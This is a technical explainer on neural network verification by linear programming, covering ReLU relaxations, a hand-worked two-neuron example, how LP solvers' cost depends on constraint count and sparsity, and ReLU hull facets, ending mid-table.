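# How the number of linear constraints affects the cost of neural network verification

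## How a neural network becomes a linear program

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained network behaves acceptably on every input in some region. The region usually contains infinitely many points, so they cannot all be tested one by one. Many verifiers instead describe the network with linear equations and inequalities, which they pass to a linear programming solver. A linear program (LP) is the problem of minimising or maximising a linear function subject to such conditions, called constraints. The solver stores each constraint as one row of a matrix. Designers of verifiers commonly believe that fewer rows make for a faster proof.

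### What a verifier tries to prove

Nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat, so verifiers check narrower properties, as *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) explains. The most studied is robustness, which means that a small change to an image's pixels should not change the class the network assigns to it. Other properties concern safety. For example, a collision-avoidance network should turn an aircraft right when an intruder approaches from the left.

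Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, define a query as a network, a region of inputs and a set of unsafe outputs. The verifier must decide whether any input in the region leads to an unsafe output. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, write the robustness version of this question as an optimisation problem. Given an image and a radius ε, the verifier minimises, over all images within that radius, the network's score for the right class minus its score for a rival class. If this minimum is positive for every rival class, the network classifies every image within the radius correctly.

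Exact verification is NP-complete for networks built from ReLUs (defined below), and every known exact method can take exponential time in the worst case. Many verifiers therefore solve an easier problem. They replace the set of true input-output pairs with a larger convex set, called a relaxation, and minimise the margin over that set. A relaxation is sound if it includes every true input-output pair. The minimum over a sound relaxation is never higher than the true minimum, so if it is positive, the property holds.

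A negative result is inconclusive on its own, because the point that attains the minimum may be one of the false points, which the relaxation contains but the network can never produce. The verifier can check by running the real network on the input part of that point. If the property breaks there, the input is a counterexample. Otherwise, the property is neither proved nor disproved. Li and colleagues therefore distinguish complete verifiers, whose "not verified" guarantees that a counterexample exists, from incomplete ones, whose "not verified" may only mean that the relaxation was too loose.

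### From layers to rows

A feed-forward network alternates between affine layers, which compute weighted sums of their inputs and add constants, and activation layers, which apply a simple nonlinear function to each result. This function is most often the ReLU (rectified linear unit), y = max(0, x). Verifiers such as PRIMA, built at ETH Zurich (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2022), collect linear constraints for the whole network, write the property to be verified as a linear objective, and use a linear programming (LP) solver to bound that objective.

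Affine layers give no trouble. Each neuron's weighted sum is already a linear equation, so it becomes one equality row and loses nothing.

The ReLU is the hard part to express with linear constraints, and how hard it is depends on the values its input x can take. Suppose the verifier has a lower bound l and an upper bound u on x. If l ≥ 0, the output is always y = x, and if u ≤ 0, it is always y = 0. In both cases the neuron is stable, and a single linear equation describes it exactly. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable. Its graph is flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (u, u), so no single linear equation describes it.

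Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, introduced the standard remedy, three inequalities:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ x
- y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

The three constraints together enclose a triangle whose corners are the two endpoints and the bend of the ReLU's graph. No smaller convex set contains the whole graph, so this triangle relaxation is the tightest possible for a single ReLU considered alone. An unstable neuron therefore adds three rows to the linear program, compared with one for a stable neuron.

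The same triangle also results from relaxing an exact encoding of an unstable ReLU. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), where some variables must take whole values, can encode the ReLU exactly with an extra variable a, equal to 0 or 1, and four constraints: y ≥ x, y ≥ 0, y ≤ u·a and y ≤ x − l(1 − a). *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a may be any number between 0 and 1, the possible pairs (x, y) are exactly those in the triangle. So two LPs can have different numbers of constraints and variables and still give the same bound.

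### Polytopes, facets and redundant rows

A polytope is a bounded region with flat sides, such as a triangle. It can be described by a list of linear inequalities, called its H-representation, or by a list of its corners, called its V-representation. LP solvers work from the inequalities. For a triangle both lists have three entries, but in higher dimensions their lengths can differ enormously. For example, images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels. The box of permitted images around one of them has 2^784 corners, but it can be described with 1,568 inequalities, two per pixel.

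A facet is a face of the highest dimension, such as an edge of a polygon or a side of a cube. A full-dimensional polytope needs exactly one inequality for each facet. Any further inequality is redundant, meaning that deleting it leaves the region unchanged. For example, the three triangle rows make separate rows for the bounds l ≤ x ≤ u redundant, because y ≥ 0 and the upper line together force x ≥ l, while y ≥ x and the upper line force x ≤ u. *Boosting Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxation for Neural Network Verification* (2023) reports redundancy on a larger scale, where a verifier relaxes neurons in groups and the constraints of some groups follow from those of others.

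### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a network has two inputs, z1 and z2, each between −1 and 1. The hidden layer computes x1 = z1 + z2 and x2 = z1 − z2 and applies a ReLU to each, giving y1 and y2. The output is y1 + y2. Both x1 and x2 range from −2 to 2, so both neurons are unstable. With l = −2 and u = 2, the upper line of the triangle gives the constraint y ≤ 0.5x + 1 for each neuron.

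| Part of the network | Constraints | Rows |
|---|---|---|
| Input region | −1 ≤ z1 ≤ 1, −1 ≤ z2 ≤ 1 | 4 |
| Hidden affine layer | x1 = z1 + z2, x2 = z1 − z2 | 2 |
| First ReLU | y1 ≥ 0, y1 ≥ x1, y1 ≤ 0.5x1 + 1 | 3 |
| Second ReLU | y2 ≥ 0, y2 ≥ x2, y2 ≤ 0.5x2 + 1 | 3 |
| Output | output = y1 + y2 | 1 |

That makes 13 rows. The real network's maximum output is 2. If both ReLUs are active, the output is x1 + x2 = 2·z1, which is at most 2. If only one is active, the output is x1 or x2, which is also at most 2.

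The LP gives 3, because adding the two upper lines yields y1 + y2 ≤ 0.5(x1 + x2) + 2 = z1 + 2, and z1 is at most 1. At z1 = 1 and z2 = 0, both x1 and x2 equal 1, and the relaxation permits y1 = y2 = 1.5, although the true values are both 1. Each triangle is as tight as it can be for its own neuron. The looseness comes from relaxing each neuron separately, without using the fact that x1 and x2 cannot both be near 2.

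The LP gives an upper bound of 3 on the output, which proves that the output never exceeds 3.5. The bound is too loose to prove that the output never exceeds 2.5, although this is true. It also can't determine whether the output ever exceeds 1.5. Running the network at z1 = 1, z2 = 0 shows that it does, because the output there is 2.

Suppose we shrink the input region so that z1 lies between 0.5 and 1, and z2 between −0.5 and 0.5. Then neither x1 nor x2 can be negative, so both neurons are stable and two equalities replace the six ReLU inequalities. The LP drops to 9 rows, and its bound of 2 is exact. Both improvements come from knowing l and u more precisely.

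### Where the bounds on each neuron come from

The crudest way to get l and u is interval arithmetic, which computes ranges one layer at a time. On the small network, it gives the correct range of −2 to 2 for x1 and x2. At the output, it adds two separate maxima of 2 to get an upper bound of 4.

DeepPoly and CROWN, two widely used methods of fast bound propagation, do better with little computation. They keep the upper line of each triangle but only one of the two lower ones, then substitute backwards through the layers until the expression contains only inputs. On the small network, this substitution is the sum worked out above, z1 + 2 ≤ 3, so it gives the same bound as the LP without an LP solver. The two bounds do not always match. Liao and colleagues note that the LP's triangle is the intersection of the two shapes DeepPoly must choose between, which makes the LP generally more accurate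 but slower.

The third way is to use LPs for the intermediate bounds as well. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) describes keeping the constraints and replacing the objective with the neuron's input value x. Minimising x gives l and maximising it gives u, so a verifier that does this for every neuron solves two LPs per neuron, as *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) states. Ehlers starts from interval arithmetic, tightens every variable's bounds by LP, rebuilds the triangles from the tighter bounds, and can then repeat the tightening and rebuilding.

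These LPs also grow with depth. *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (Rubies-Royo, Calandra and colleagues, 2019) writes out the matrix and shows that each further layer adds three blocks of rows, one for each side of the triangle. A common test network has nine hidden layers of 200 neurons, or 1,800 in total, so one full round takes up to 3,600 LPs for a single image. If all the neurons are unstable, each LP for the ninth layer includes 4,800 ReLU rows from the eight layers before it.

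Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, carried out this procedure in full. The LPs within one layer do not depend on each other, so the team spread them over a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes. Their experiments took more than 22 CPU-years. According to Li and colleagues, the method takes several hours to several days on a typical network for a single image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. People want smaller LPs because the time spent on each one adds up.

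### The claim that fewer constraints mean faster verification

Müller and colleagues list "fewer constraints" among the merits of PRIMA's algorithms. Ma, Li and Bai (2024), in *ReLU Hull Approximation*, make the same argument central to WraLU, their tool for generating constraints that tie several neurons together. They report that building WraLU into PRIMA cuts both the number of constraints that reach the LP solver and the solving time by up to half. The project page of *WraAct* (2025), a later tool that extends the approach to other activation functions, reports 50% fewer constraints on average and claims that LP and MILP solving is faster as a result. The general claim is that, of two relaxations of the same network, the one with fewer constraints leads to faster verification.

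The same network can be written as a linear program with different numbers of constraints. In the small network, one can replace x1 with z1 + z2 and x2 with z1 − z2, and use y1 + y2 directly as the objective. This removes the three equalities and leaves 10 rows, none of them redundant, with the same bound of 3. Rubies-Royo and colleagues write their LPs this way. But the substitution copies each neuron's weights into two rows instead of one. For a layer of 100 unstable neurons with 100 inputs and no zero weights, it reduces the rows from 400 to 300 but raises the number of nonzero matrix entries from 10,600 to 20,300. Which version counts as smaller depends on what determines the solver's running time, and that varies between algorithms.

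The other part is tightness, because a small relaxation is useless if it is too loose. The triangle LP is loose on many networks even with the best possible l and u. Salman and colleagues tested it on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained on adversarial examples, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1. Their full LP method could not rule out a successful attack on 61.6% of the test images. An exact MILP solver with an hour's limit reduced this to 34.4%, and it found actual attacks, or wrong answers on the unaltered image, for 16.3%. On a network of the same shape trained specifically to suit LP-based verification, the LP's figure was 17.2% against a true value of 14.5%. The looseness depends heavily on how the network was trained, and it is large for ordinary networks. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024)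 proves that relaxing neurons jointly does not eliminate the looseness in general either, though it can do things that single-neuron relaxations cannot.

Network size is also a poor predictor of how hard verification will be. Liao and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier that splits hard problems into cases, on a network with 500 ReLUs, and it left half of the images undecided with a time limit of 2,000 seconds. On a network with 107,496 ReLUs, it left none undecided. The larger network's training had made it easy to verify but left it able to classify only 29% of images correctly.

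In the small network, four of the 13 rows, the lower bounds y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x for each neuron, don't affect the bound of 3, so a verifier could delete them and get the same answer from 9 rows. But a tighter bound can require more rows. *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, 2019) uses the same hidden layer as an example and derives one extra row that involves both neurons, 2·y1 + 2·y2 − x1 − x2 ≤ 2. Adding it to the original 13 rows lowers the LP's bound to 2, the true maximum.

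The 14-row LP proves the property "never exceeds 2.5" in one solve. The 13-row LP gives a bound of 3, which is too high to prove it, so the verifier has to split into cases. Fixing the first ReLU as inactive gives a bound of 2, which proves the property for that case. Fixing it as active still gives 3, so the verifier also has to split on the second ReLU, and both resulting cases give 2. The verifier therefore solves five LPs instead of one, though each has fewer rows than the 14-row LP.

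## How a solver's work depends on the number of constraints

An LP solver works in repeated steps called iterations, so its running time is roughly the number of iterations multiplied by the time each one takes. The number of constraints can change both, and how much depends on the algorithm. The three families in use are simplex methods (from the mid-20th century), interior-point methods (from the 1980s), and first-order methods (competitive since the 2020s). *Empirical Asymptotic Runtime Analysis of Linear Programming Algorithms* (Rothberg, 2026), a study from the solver company Gurobi, finds that none of the three clearly dominates.

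Three numbers describe the size of an LP: the number of rows (m, one per constraint), columns (n, one per variable) and nonzero entries in its constraint matrix, A. *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (Bach, Black and colleagues, 2025) points out that less than 0.1% of the entries are nonzero in most practical LPs. Solvers store only the nonzero entries.

Solvers store limits on a single variable, such as z1 ≤ 1 or y1 ≥ 0, in a separate list of bounds rather than as rows of A. Six of the 13 constraints in the small network above are such limits, so A has only seven rows. The solver turns each remaining inequality into an equation by adding a slack variable equal to the gap between its two sides. Each of these inequalities therefore adds a column to A as well as a row.

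### The simplex method

If an LP's feasible region is a polytope, at least one of its corners is optimal. The simplex method starts at a corner, repeatedly moves to a neighbouring corner that improves the objective, and stops when no neighbour is better. Each move is called a pivot.

The solver represents a corner by a basis, which is a choice of m columns of A. These columns form an m × m matrix B. Each variable outside the basis equals one of its bounds, and solving a system of equations with B gives the values of the others. A pivot swaps one column of B for another column of A. The number of rows, m, therefore sets the size of the systems that the solver handles at every pivot.

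To solve these systems quickly, the solver factorises B into two triangular matrices, updates the factors after each pivot, and occasionally recomputes them from scratch. In *Parallelizing the dual revised simplex method*, Huangfu and Hall (2015) timed each part of a simplex code and found that factorising B, updating the factors and solving with them took about 65% of the time. Multiplying a vector by A took another 18%, and that time depends on the number of nonzeros in A.

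Doubling the rows often doesn't make each pivot much slower. Suppose an LP has 200 variables and 10,000 inequalities. The basis matrix B then has 10,000 columns, but at most 200 of them can belong to the original variables. The other 9,800 or more belong to slack variables, and each of these columns has a single nonzero, so it takes almost no work to factorise. The difficult part of B therefore has at most 200 rows and 200 columns. Rows that are not tight at the current corner add little work, but the solver still updates a value for each of them.

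When rows far outnumber columns, it can also help to solve the dual. Every LP has a dual LP with one variable for each original row and one row for each original variable, and if an optimum exists, the two have the same optimal value. In the example above, the dual has 200 rows, so its basis matrix is only 200 by 200. Its 10,000 columns matter less, because each pivot needs just one promising column and the solver can leave out most of the others. *Improved Bounds on the Phase Transition for the Hard-Core Model in 2-Dimensions* (2013), a paper on a model from statistical physics, calls this a standard technique and applies it to an LP with about 10 billion constraints and 1 million variables. In terms of the original LP, the solver adds constraints only as they prove necessary.

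The number of pivots is harder to predict. In 1972 Klee and Minty described a slightly squashed cube, with d variables and 2d inequalities, on which a simplex method can take exponentially many pivots. Researchers have since built similar examples for almost every major rule for choosing pivots. In practice, though, the number of pivots grows roughly linearly with the dimensions of the problem, according to *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (2025).

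Bach and colleagues narrowed this gap between theory and practice. They studied how real solvers work, including the small random changes that solvers make to the constraints, and proved a polynomial bound on the expected number of pivots for a simplex method with those features. With the other quantities held fixed, the bound grows as d^1.5 (up to logarithmic factors), where d is the number of variables, but only logarithmically in the number of inequalities. This gives little reason to expect that halving the number of inequalities will halve the number of pivots, though it does not prove that extra inequalities have no effect on the pivot count.

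After a small change to an LP, the simplex method can restart from the last basis instead of from scratch. This helps verifiers that compute bounds for every neuron in a layer, because they solve many LPs with the same constraints but different objectives. The time for each LP then depends partly on how far its optimum is from the previous one.

### Interior-point methods

Interior-point methods, also called barrier methods, move through the inside of the feasible region. At each iteration the solver computes a direction d from a linear system, which in its most compact form is

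A D Aᵀ d = r,

where D is a diagonal matrix that changes from one iteration to the next. The matrix A D Aᵀ has m rows and m columns. If it were completely dense, the work of factorising it would grow as m³, and halving the rows would make each iteration about eight times cheaper. No other algorithm gives the claim about fewer constraints such strong support.

Usually, however, A D Aᵀ is sparse. Its entry in row i and column j can be nonzero only if constraints i and j have a variable in common. A variable that appears in 1,000 constraints therefore has 1,000 nonzeros in A but produces a million in A D Aᵀ. *Harder, better, faster, stronger* (2022), a study of energy models, notes that a few dense columns in A make A D Aᵀ dense, while a few dense rows do not. Fully connected networks give A many dense columns because each neuron's output appears in the equation of every neuron in the next layer.

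Factorising a sparse matrix also creates new nonzeros, called fill-in. The amount depends on the order in which the solver eliminates rows and columns, so it first looks for a good order. It does this only once, because the pattern of nonzeros stays the same throughout. Zanetti and Gondzio (2025), in *A factorisation-based regularised interior point method using the augmented system*, describe a new interior-point code for HiGHS, an open-source solver. They can estimate its running time from the number of nonzeros in the factor and the number of arithmetic operations, both known before the first numerical factorisation. These are better measures of an LP's size than its row count.

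Their code can also use the larger augmented system, which has m + n rows but contains A itself instead of A D Aᵀ. The code compares the two systems and picks the better one. The augmented system gives the solver more freedom to choose the order of elimination. If there are many inequalities and few variables, the solver can eliminate the inequalities first, which leaves a matrix with one row and one column per variable. An extra inequality then adds entries only between the variables it contains, and the matrix stays the same size.

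Using the structure of the constraint matrix can make a huge number of constraints manageable. *Approximate Dynamic Programming via a Smoothed Linear Program* (2009) describes an LP with about 6.6 million constraints and 300,000 variables, both of which grow with the number of states the method samples. If the solver uses the matrix's structure, the work per iteration grows linearly with the number of sampled states instead of with the cube of the number of variables.

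Standard theory bounds the number of iterations an interior-point method needs by a constant times √N · log(1/ε), where N is the number of inequalities, including bounds on variables, and ε is the required accuracy. Halving N therefore lowers the bound by 29%. In practice, solvers usually need far fewer iterations, often a few dozen even for large LPs. The number of rows affects the running time mainly by changing how long each iteration takes.

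Many applications then need an extra stage called crossover, which turns the interior solution into a corner. Rothberg found that crossover time often grows faster with problem size than the time for the iterations. A verifier that needs only a bound can skip crossover.

### First-order methods and GPUs

First-order methods avoid matrix factorisation. The best known is PDLP (Applegate, Díaz et al., 2025), which is built on the primal-dual hybrid gradient method (PDHG). PDHG keeps a value for each variable and a multiplier for each row of the constraint matrix. At each iteration, it moves the variables in a direction that improves the objective, adjusted for the multipliers, and returns any variable that has crossed a bound to that bound. It then updates each row's multiplier according to how far the row is from being satisfied.

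These updates need one multiplication by A and one by its transpose. Each multiplication uses every nonzero once, so the work per iteration depends mainly on the number of nonzeros and less on the number of rows and columns. An LP with 10,000 rows of 6 nonzeros each takes about as much work per iteration as one with 300 rows of 200 each, because both have 60,000 nonzeros.

Multiplications like these suit graphics processors (GPUs) and take little memory. In *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions*, Lu and Yang (2025) measured memory use on 383 LPs. Factorising AAᵀ needed an average of 481 MB of extra GPU memory, compared with less than 1 MB for a matrix-vector multiplication. Applegate and colleagues tested eleven much larger LPs, with 125 million to 6.3 billion nonzeros. Gurobi's interior-point code exceeded a terabyte of memory on eight of them.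 PDLP solved eight of the eleven to within 1% of the optimum, in up to six days each.

First-order methods can need many iterations, and the number depends on how well conditioned the LP is. An LP is badly conditioned if a point can almost satisfy the conditions for optimality and still be far from any solution, as can happen when two constraints are nearly parallel. Lu and Yang measure this with a condition number κ. With restarts, PDHG needs a number of iterations proportional to κ · log(1/ε), and without them the bound is proportional to κ². Deleting a constraint can improve the conditioning, worsen it or leave it unchanged.

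Applegate and colleagues cite a bound on the number of iterations that grows as m^2.5 times the square root of the number of nonzeros, where m is the number of rows. But it covers only totally unimodular LPs, whose matrix entries are all 0, 1 or −1. A neural network's weights are arbitrary numbers, so a verifier's LPs generally fall outside this class.

First-order solutions are also less accurate. Rothberg gives average constraint violations of about 10⁻¹⁰ for simplex, 10⁻⁸ for interior-point methods and 10⁻⁴ for PDHG on a standard set of LPs. In verification, a solution that slightly violates the constraints can put the bound on the wrong side of the true optimum. Applegate and colleagues give an example from electricity planning, where another first-order solver, SCS, stopped at its default accuracy with an objective more than 13% off. A verifier can avoid this problem by computing its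 bound from a feasible dual solution, which gives a valid bound even if it is not optimal.

GPU solvers are improving quickly. *cuPDLPx* (2025) reports speeds two to six times those of cuPDLP, an earlier GPU version of PDLP. *H-PDLP* (Lu and Tang, 2026) presents a solver that still avoids factorisation and can also prove that an LP has no feasible solution, which is useful when a verifier splits a problem into cases and one of them is impossible.

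### How running time grows with size

Rothberg measured directly how running time grows with the size of the LP. He used a language model to write generators for six families of LPs, such as airline scheduling and gas networks, and produced 100 LPs of increasing size for each family. He fitted the running time of the iterations to a power of the number of nonzeros. All three algorithms solved enough LPs in three of the families to allow a comparison. The table gives the 95% confidence intervals for the exponent.

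| Kind of LP | Dual simplex | Interior-point | PDHG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production planning | 1.46–1.64 | 1.64–1.71 | 1.03–1.07 |
| Telecom network design | 1.67–2.27 | 1.48–1.55 | 1.26–1.44 |
| Power generation | 1.92–2.06 | 1.57–1.71 | 1.57–1.99 |

In production planning, doubling the nonzeros multiplies the solve time by about 2.9 for dual simplex (the most widely used form of the simplex method), 3.2 for interior-point and 2.1 for PDHG. The rows, columns and nonzeros in these families all grow together, because a larger LP describes a larger factory or network. When a verifier deletes half its joint constraints, the neural network still has the same neurons and weights. Rothberg's exponents do not measure the effect of changing only the number of rows, so we cannot conclude from them that the verifier's LP would take about a third of the time.

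### How much a joint constraint adds

A constraint that relates k neurons of one layer involves at most 2k variables, an input and an output for each neuron. A constraint on three neurons therefore has at most six nonzero coefficients, and 26 such constraints add at most 156. That is fewer than in the equation for a single neuron in a fully connected layer with 200 inputs, which has 201 nonzero coefficients, one for each weight and one for the neuron itself.

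The difference is just as large for a whole layer. Suppose a layer has 200 unstable neurons and 200 inputs, and the verifier forms 100 groups of three neurons, with 26 joint constraints per group.

| Part of the layer | Rows | Nonzeros |
|---|---|---|
| Affine equations | 200 | 40,200 |
| Triangle relaxations | 600 | 1,000 |
| Joint constraints | 2,600 | 15,600 |
| Total | 3,400 | 56,800 |

The joint constraints increase the number of rows from 800 to 3,400, but the number of nonzeros by only 38%. Deleting half of the joint constraints removes 38% of the rows and 14% of the nonzeros. This would reduce the computation in each iteration of a first-order method by at most about 14%.

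An interior-point method's work depends on the order of elimination. In the compact system, a joint constraint that contains a neuron's output shares a variable with all 200 equations of the next layer, so the 26 rows of one group can create 5,200 entries. If the solver eliminates the joint constraints first, the same 26 rows contribute only to a 6-by-6 block, because they involve six variables.

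The proportions differ in a convolutional layer, where each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the image. With a patch of 3 by 3 pixels and three colour channels, a neuron's equation has 28 nonzeros, so 26 joint constraints have about as many nonzeros as five or six of these equations. Cutting joint constraints should therefore save relatively more in such a layer.

With nine such fully connected layers and the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the whole LP has about 630,000 nonzeros. Lu and Yang tested 269 LPs from other fields, each with between 100,000 and 1 million nonzeros. After presolve (a clean-up stage described below) and at moderate accuracy, Gurobi's interior-point method took 1.2 seconds on average, its dual simplex 4.2, and the faster of two GPU solvers 4.0, so a GPU solver is not always faster at this size.

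### Testing the claim

The argument that fewer constraints make an LP faster to solve relies on four premises:

- Every row adds noticeable work to each iteration.
- Deleting rows does not increase the number of iterations.
- The solver would not have removed the rows by itself.
- The deleted rows are no sparser than the rows that remain.

Each is true in some cases and false in others.

**Work per iteration.** Reducing the number of constraints most reliably reduces the work per iteration in an interior-point method whose compact system is dense, because every row adds work there. In a solver that treats constraints such as y ≥ 0 as bounds, deleting that constraint for each neuron in a 200-neuron layer would shorten the verifier's list by 200 but remove no rows from the solver's matrix.

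**Number of iterations.** Adding a constraint can shorten the simplex method's path to the optimum. For example, suppose the path up one side of a polygon follows a chain of ten short edges, passing through eleven corners before it continues to the optimum at the top. A constraint that cuts off the whole chain but leaves the top alone replaces the ten edges with one long edge, so the path passes through only two corners there. Deleting that constraint would make the path longer without changing the optimum.

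Degeneracy makes the effect harder to predict. A corner is degenerate if more constraints are tight there than are needed to define it, and the simplex method can then make pivots that change the basis but stay at the same corner. The small network's LP, for example, has seven variables and three equations, so four tight inequalities are enough to define a corner. At the optimal corner z1 = z2 = 1, five are tight: the two limits on the inputs, the upper lines of both triangles, and y1 ≥ x1. Triangles built from exact bounds always produce corners like this, because the upper line meets y = x exactly where x reaches its maximum.

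Deleting y1 ≥ x1 removes the tie and still gives the bound of 3, so here fewer rows may also mean fewer wasted pivots. But in a degenerate LP, the path depends on how the solver breaks ties, and deleting a row can make the path longer or shorter. Solvers reduce the effects of degeneracy by shifting constraints or objectives by tiny random amounts, comparable to their error tolerance, which is often about 10⁻⁶. Degeneracy matters less to interior-point methods, which never visit corners. Applegate and colleagues note that first-order methods can converge slowly when an LP is nearly degenerate.

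**Presolve.** Before the main algorithm starts, nearly every solver runs presolve, which removes obvious redundancies, tightens bounds and fixes variables where it can. Presolve is fast, and in Rothberg's tests its running time grew almost linearly with the number of nonzeros. On Lu and Yang's 383 LPs, Gurobi's presolve reduced the average solving time at moderate accuracy from 14.9 to 4.7 seconds for the interior-point method, from 21.8 to 11.8 for dual simplex and from 8.6 to 5.0 for the faster GPU solver. Deleting rows accounts for only part of this reduction, since presolve also simplifies the LP in other ways.

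A verifier saves little by deleting constraints that presolve would have removed anyway. For example, y1 + y2 ≥ 0 follows from the bounds y1 ≥ 0 and y2 ≥ 0, so presolve can discard it after a quick check of the variables' ranges. The constraint y1 + y2 ≥ x1 + x2 is also redundant, because it is the sum of y1 ≥ x1 and y2 ≥ x2, but the ranges alone show only that the left side is at least 0 and the right side is at most 4.

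A thorough test for redundancy takes a lot of computation. In *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021) reverse an inequality and check whether any point satisfies the reversed inequality together with all the others. If no point does, the original inequality is redundant. This takes one LP for each row tested, or 2,600 for the joint constraints in the layer above. A verifier that avoids generating redundant rows can save work that presolve would not.

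**Sparsity.** A formulation with more rows can have fewer nonzero coefficients. In the earlier 100-neuron example, substituting the affine equations reduced the number of rows but nearly doubled the nonzeros, so a first-order method would do almost twice as much work per iteration.

Joint constraints make this worse. If the verifier substitutes the affine equations into a joint constraint on three neurons, each resulting row contains up to 200 outputs of the previous layer as well as the group's three outputs. The 26 rows of one group then have up to 5,278 nonzeros instead of 156. Keeping the equations as separate rows makes much less work for the solver when many constraints use the same neurons.

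### Redundant rows and useful rows

Deleting a redundant constraint usually helps if the solver would have spent time on it, because the bounds stay the same. If the constraint is useful, deleting it enlarges the feasible region and weakens the bound, which may make a faster solve less valuable.

Whether a constraint is useful also depends on the objective. In the small network, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x have no effect on the maximum of y1 + y2, but they are not redundant, because without them y1 and y2 could decrease without limit and the minimum would be minus infinity. *Solving L1-regularized SVMs and related linear programs* (2019) notes that when only a few constraints are tight at an optimum, a small subset of the constraints is enough to find it. A verifier with many objectives may need a different subset for each.

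Adding a useful row can also make others redundant. In the small network, the joint constraint 2·y1 + 2·y2 − x1 − x2 ≤ 2 does this. Summing y2 ≥ 0 and y2 ≥ x2 gives 2·y2 ≥ x2, and combining this with the joint constraint gives 2·y1 ≤ x1 + 2, the upper line of the first triangle. The same argument works for the second triangle, so the verifier can delete both upper lines and keep the bound of 2 with 12 rows. The new LP is tighter than the original 13-row version, with one row fewer and the same number of nonzeros.

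More often, a tighter relaxation needs a larger LP. Kronqvist, Misener and Tsay (2022), in *P-Split Formulations*, studied this trade-off in mixed-integer problems, where the solver splits into cases and solves a relaxation for each. The smallest standard formulation, big-M, has relaxations that are quick to solve, but the solver may need many cases. The convex hull formulation is tighter and usually needs fewer cases, but each relaxation is larger. They designed formulations in between and compared all three kinds on 320 problems, including some on trained ReLU networks. For many of the problems, an intermediate formulation needed about as many cases as the convex hull and took a tenth of the time. It also needed fewer cases and less time than big-M.

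In the small network, one LP with the joint constraint replaced five LPs without it. If those five take similar times, adding the constraint saves time unless it makes an LP about five times slower to solve.

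## How the input polytope determines the size of the exact ReLU hull

The joint constraint that closed the gap in the small network, 2·y1 + 2·y2 − x1 − x2 ≤ 2, is a facet of the hidden layer's ReLU hull. For a group of k neurons, the input polytope X contains every combination of values (x1, …, xk) that the neurons can receive together. Each point of X has a matching output (y1, …, yk), where yi = max(0, xi). The ReLU hull is the smallest convex set that contains all these input-output pairs. It has 2k dimensions, one for each input and one for each output.

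Given only X, a verifier cannot find tighter linear constraints for the group than the facets of this hull, but using all of them adds one row per facet. The number of facets depends on the shape and position of X, and an X with fewer inequalities can have a hull with more facets.

### Where the vertices and facets come from

With one neuron, X is the interval from l to u, and if the neuron is unstable, the hull is its triangle relaxation.

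With k neurons, the signs of the inputs divide X into up to 2^k regions (the four quadrants, for two neurons). Within a region, each ReLU is linear because its output is either always 0 or always equal to its input, so the graph over that region is a flat copy of it. Ma and colleagues prove that each of these flat pieces is a face of the hull. This is because yi ≥ 0 and yi ≥ xi hold everywhere in the hull, and on each piece, each neuron satisfies one of them with equality.

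The vertices of the hull are therefore the vertices of the pieces. They come from three places:

- the corners of X
- points where the boundary of X crosses the surfaces on which one or more inputs are zero, such as an edge of a three-dimensional X passing through the plane x1 = 0
- the origin, if it lies inside X

The inequalities yi ≥ 0 and yi ≥ xi supply 2k facets on the underside of the hull. The remaining facets, called upper facets, either limit the outputs from above or repeat a constraint of X. Ma and colleagues show that each of them has the form

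a·x + b ≥ Σ [βi·yi + γi·(yi − xi)],

where a·x + b ≥ 0 is one of the constraints of X, and the βi and γi are constants.

For example, the input polytope of the small network's hidden layer is the diamond |x1| + |x2| ≤ 2, whose lower left side is given by 2 + x1 + x2 ≥ 0. Both outputs are 0 in the lower left quadrant, so subtracting multiples of y1 and y2 leaves the inequality unchanged there but tilts it everywhere else. Subtracting 2·y1 + 2·y2 tilts it just enough to touch the rest of the graph, which gives the joint constraint 2 + x1 + x2 − 2·y1 − 2·y2 ≥ 0. Where both inputs are positive, y1 = x1 and y2 = x2, so this constraint becomes x1 + x2 ≤ 2, the opposite side of the diamond. In the other two quadrants it becomes the other two sides.

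Any linear inequality that holds strictly at the origin fits the general form after rescaling, because any linear function of the inputs and outputs without a constant term is a combination of the yi and the yi − xi. The theorem describes how to build upper facets, but it does not limit their number. Several sides of X can share one facet, as in the diamond, and one side can lead to several facets.

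### Four inputs worked by hand

The hulls of the four two-neuron inputs below have the same four lower facets (y1 ≥ 0, y1 ≥ x1, y2 ≥ 0 and y2 ≥ x2) but different upper facets. The inequalities for the diamond come from Singh and colleagues, those for the cut diamond from Müller and colleagues, and those for the triangle from Ma and colleagues.

| Input polytope | Input constraints | Hull vertices | Upper facets | Total facets |
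|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square: −2 ≤ x1 ≤ 2, −2 ≤ x2 ≤ 2 | 4 | 9 | y1 ≤ 0.5x1 + 1; y2 ≤ 0.5x2 + 1 | 6 |
| Diamond: \|x1\| + \|x2\| ≤ 2 | 4 | 5 | 2·y1 + 2·y2 − x1 − x2 ≤ 2 | 5 |
| Cut diamond: the diamond with x2 ≤ 1.2 | 5 | 7 | 2·y1 + 2·y2 − x1 − x2 ≤ 2; y2 ≤ 0.375x2 + 0.75 | 6 |
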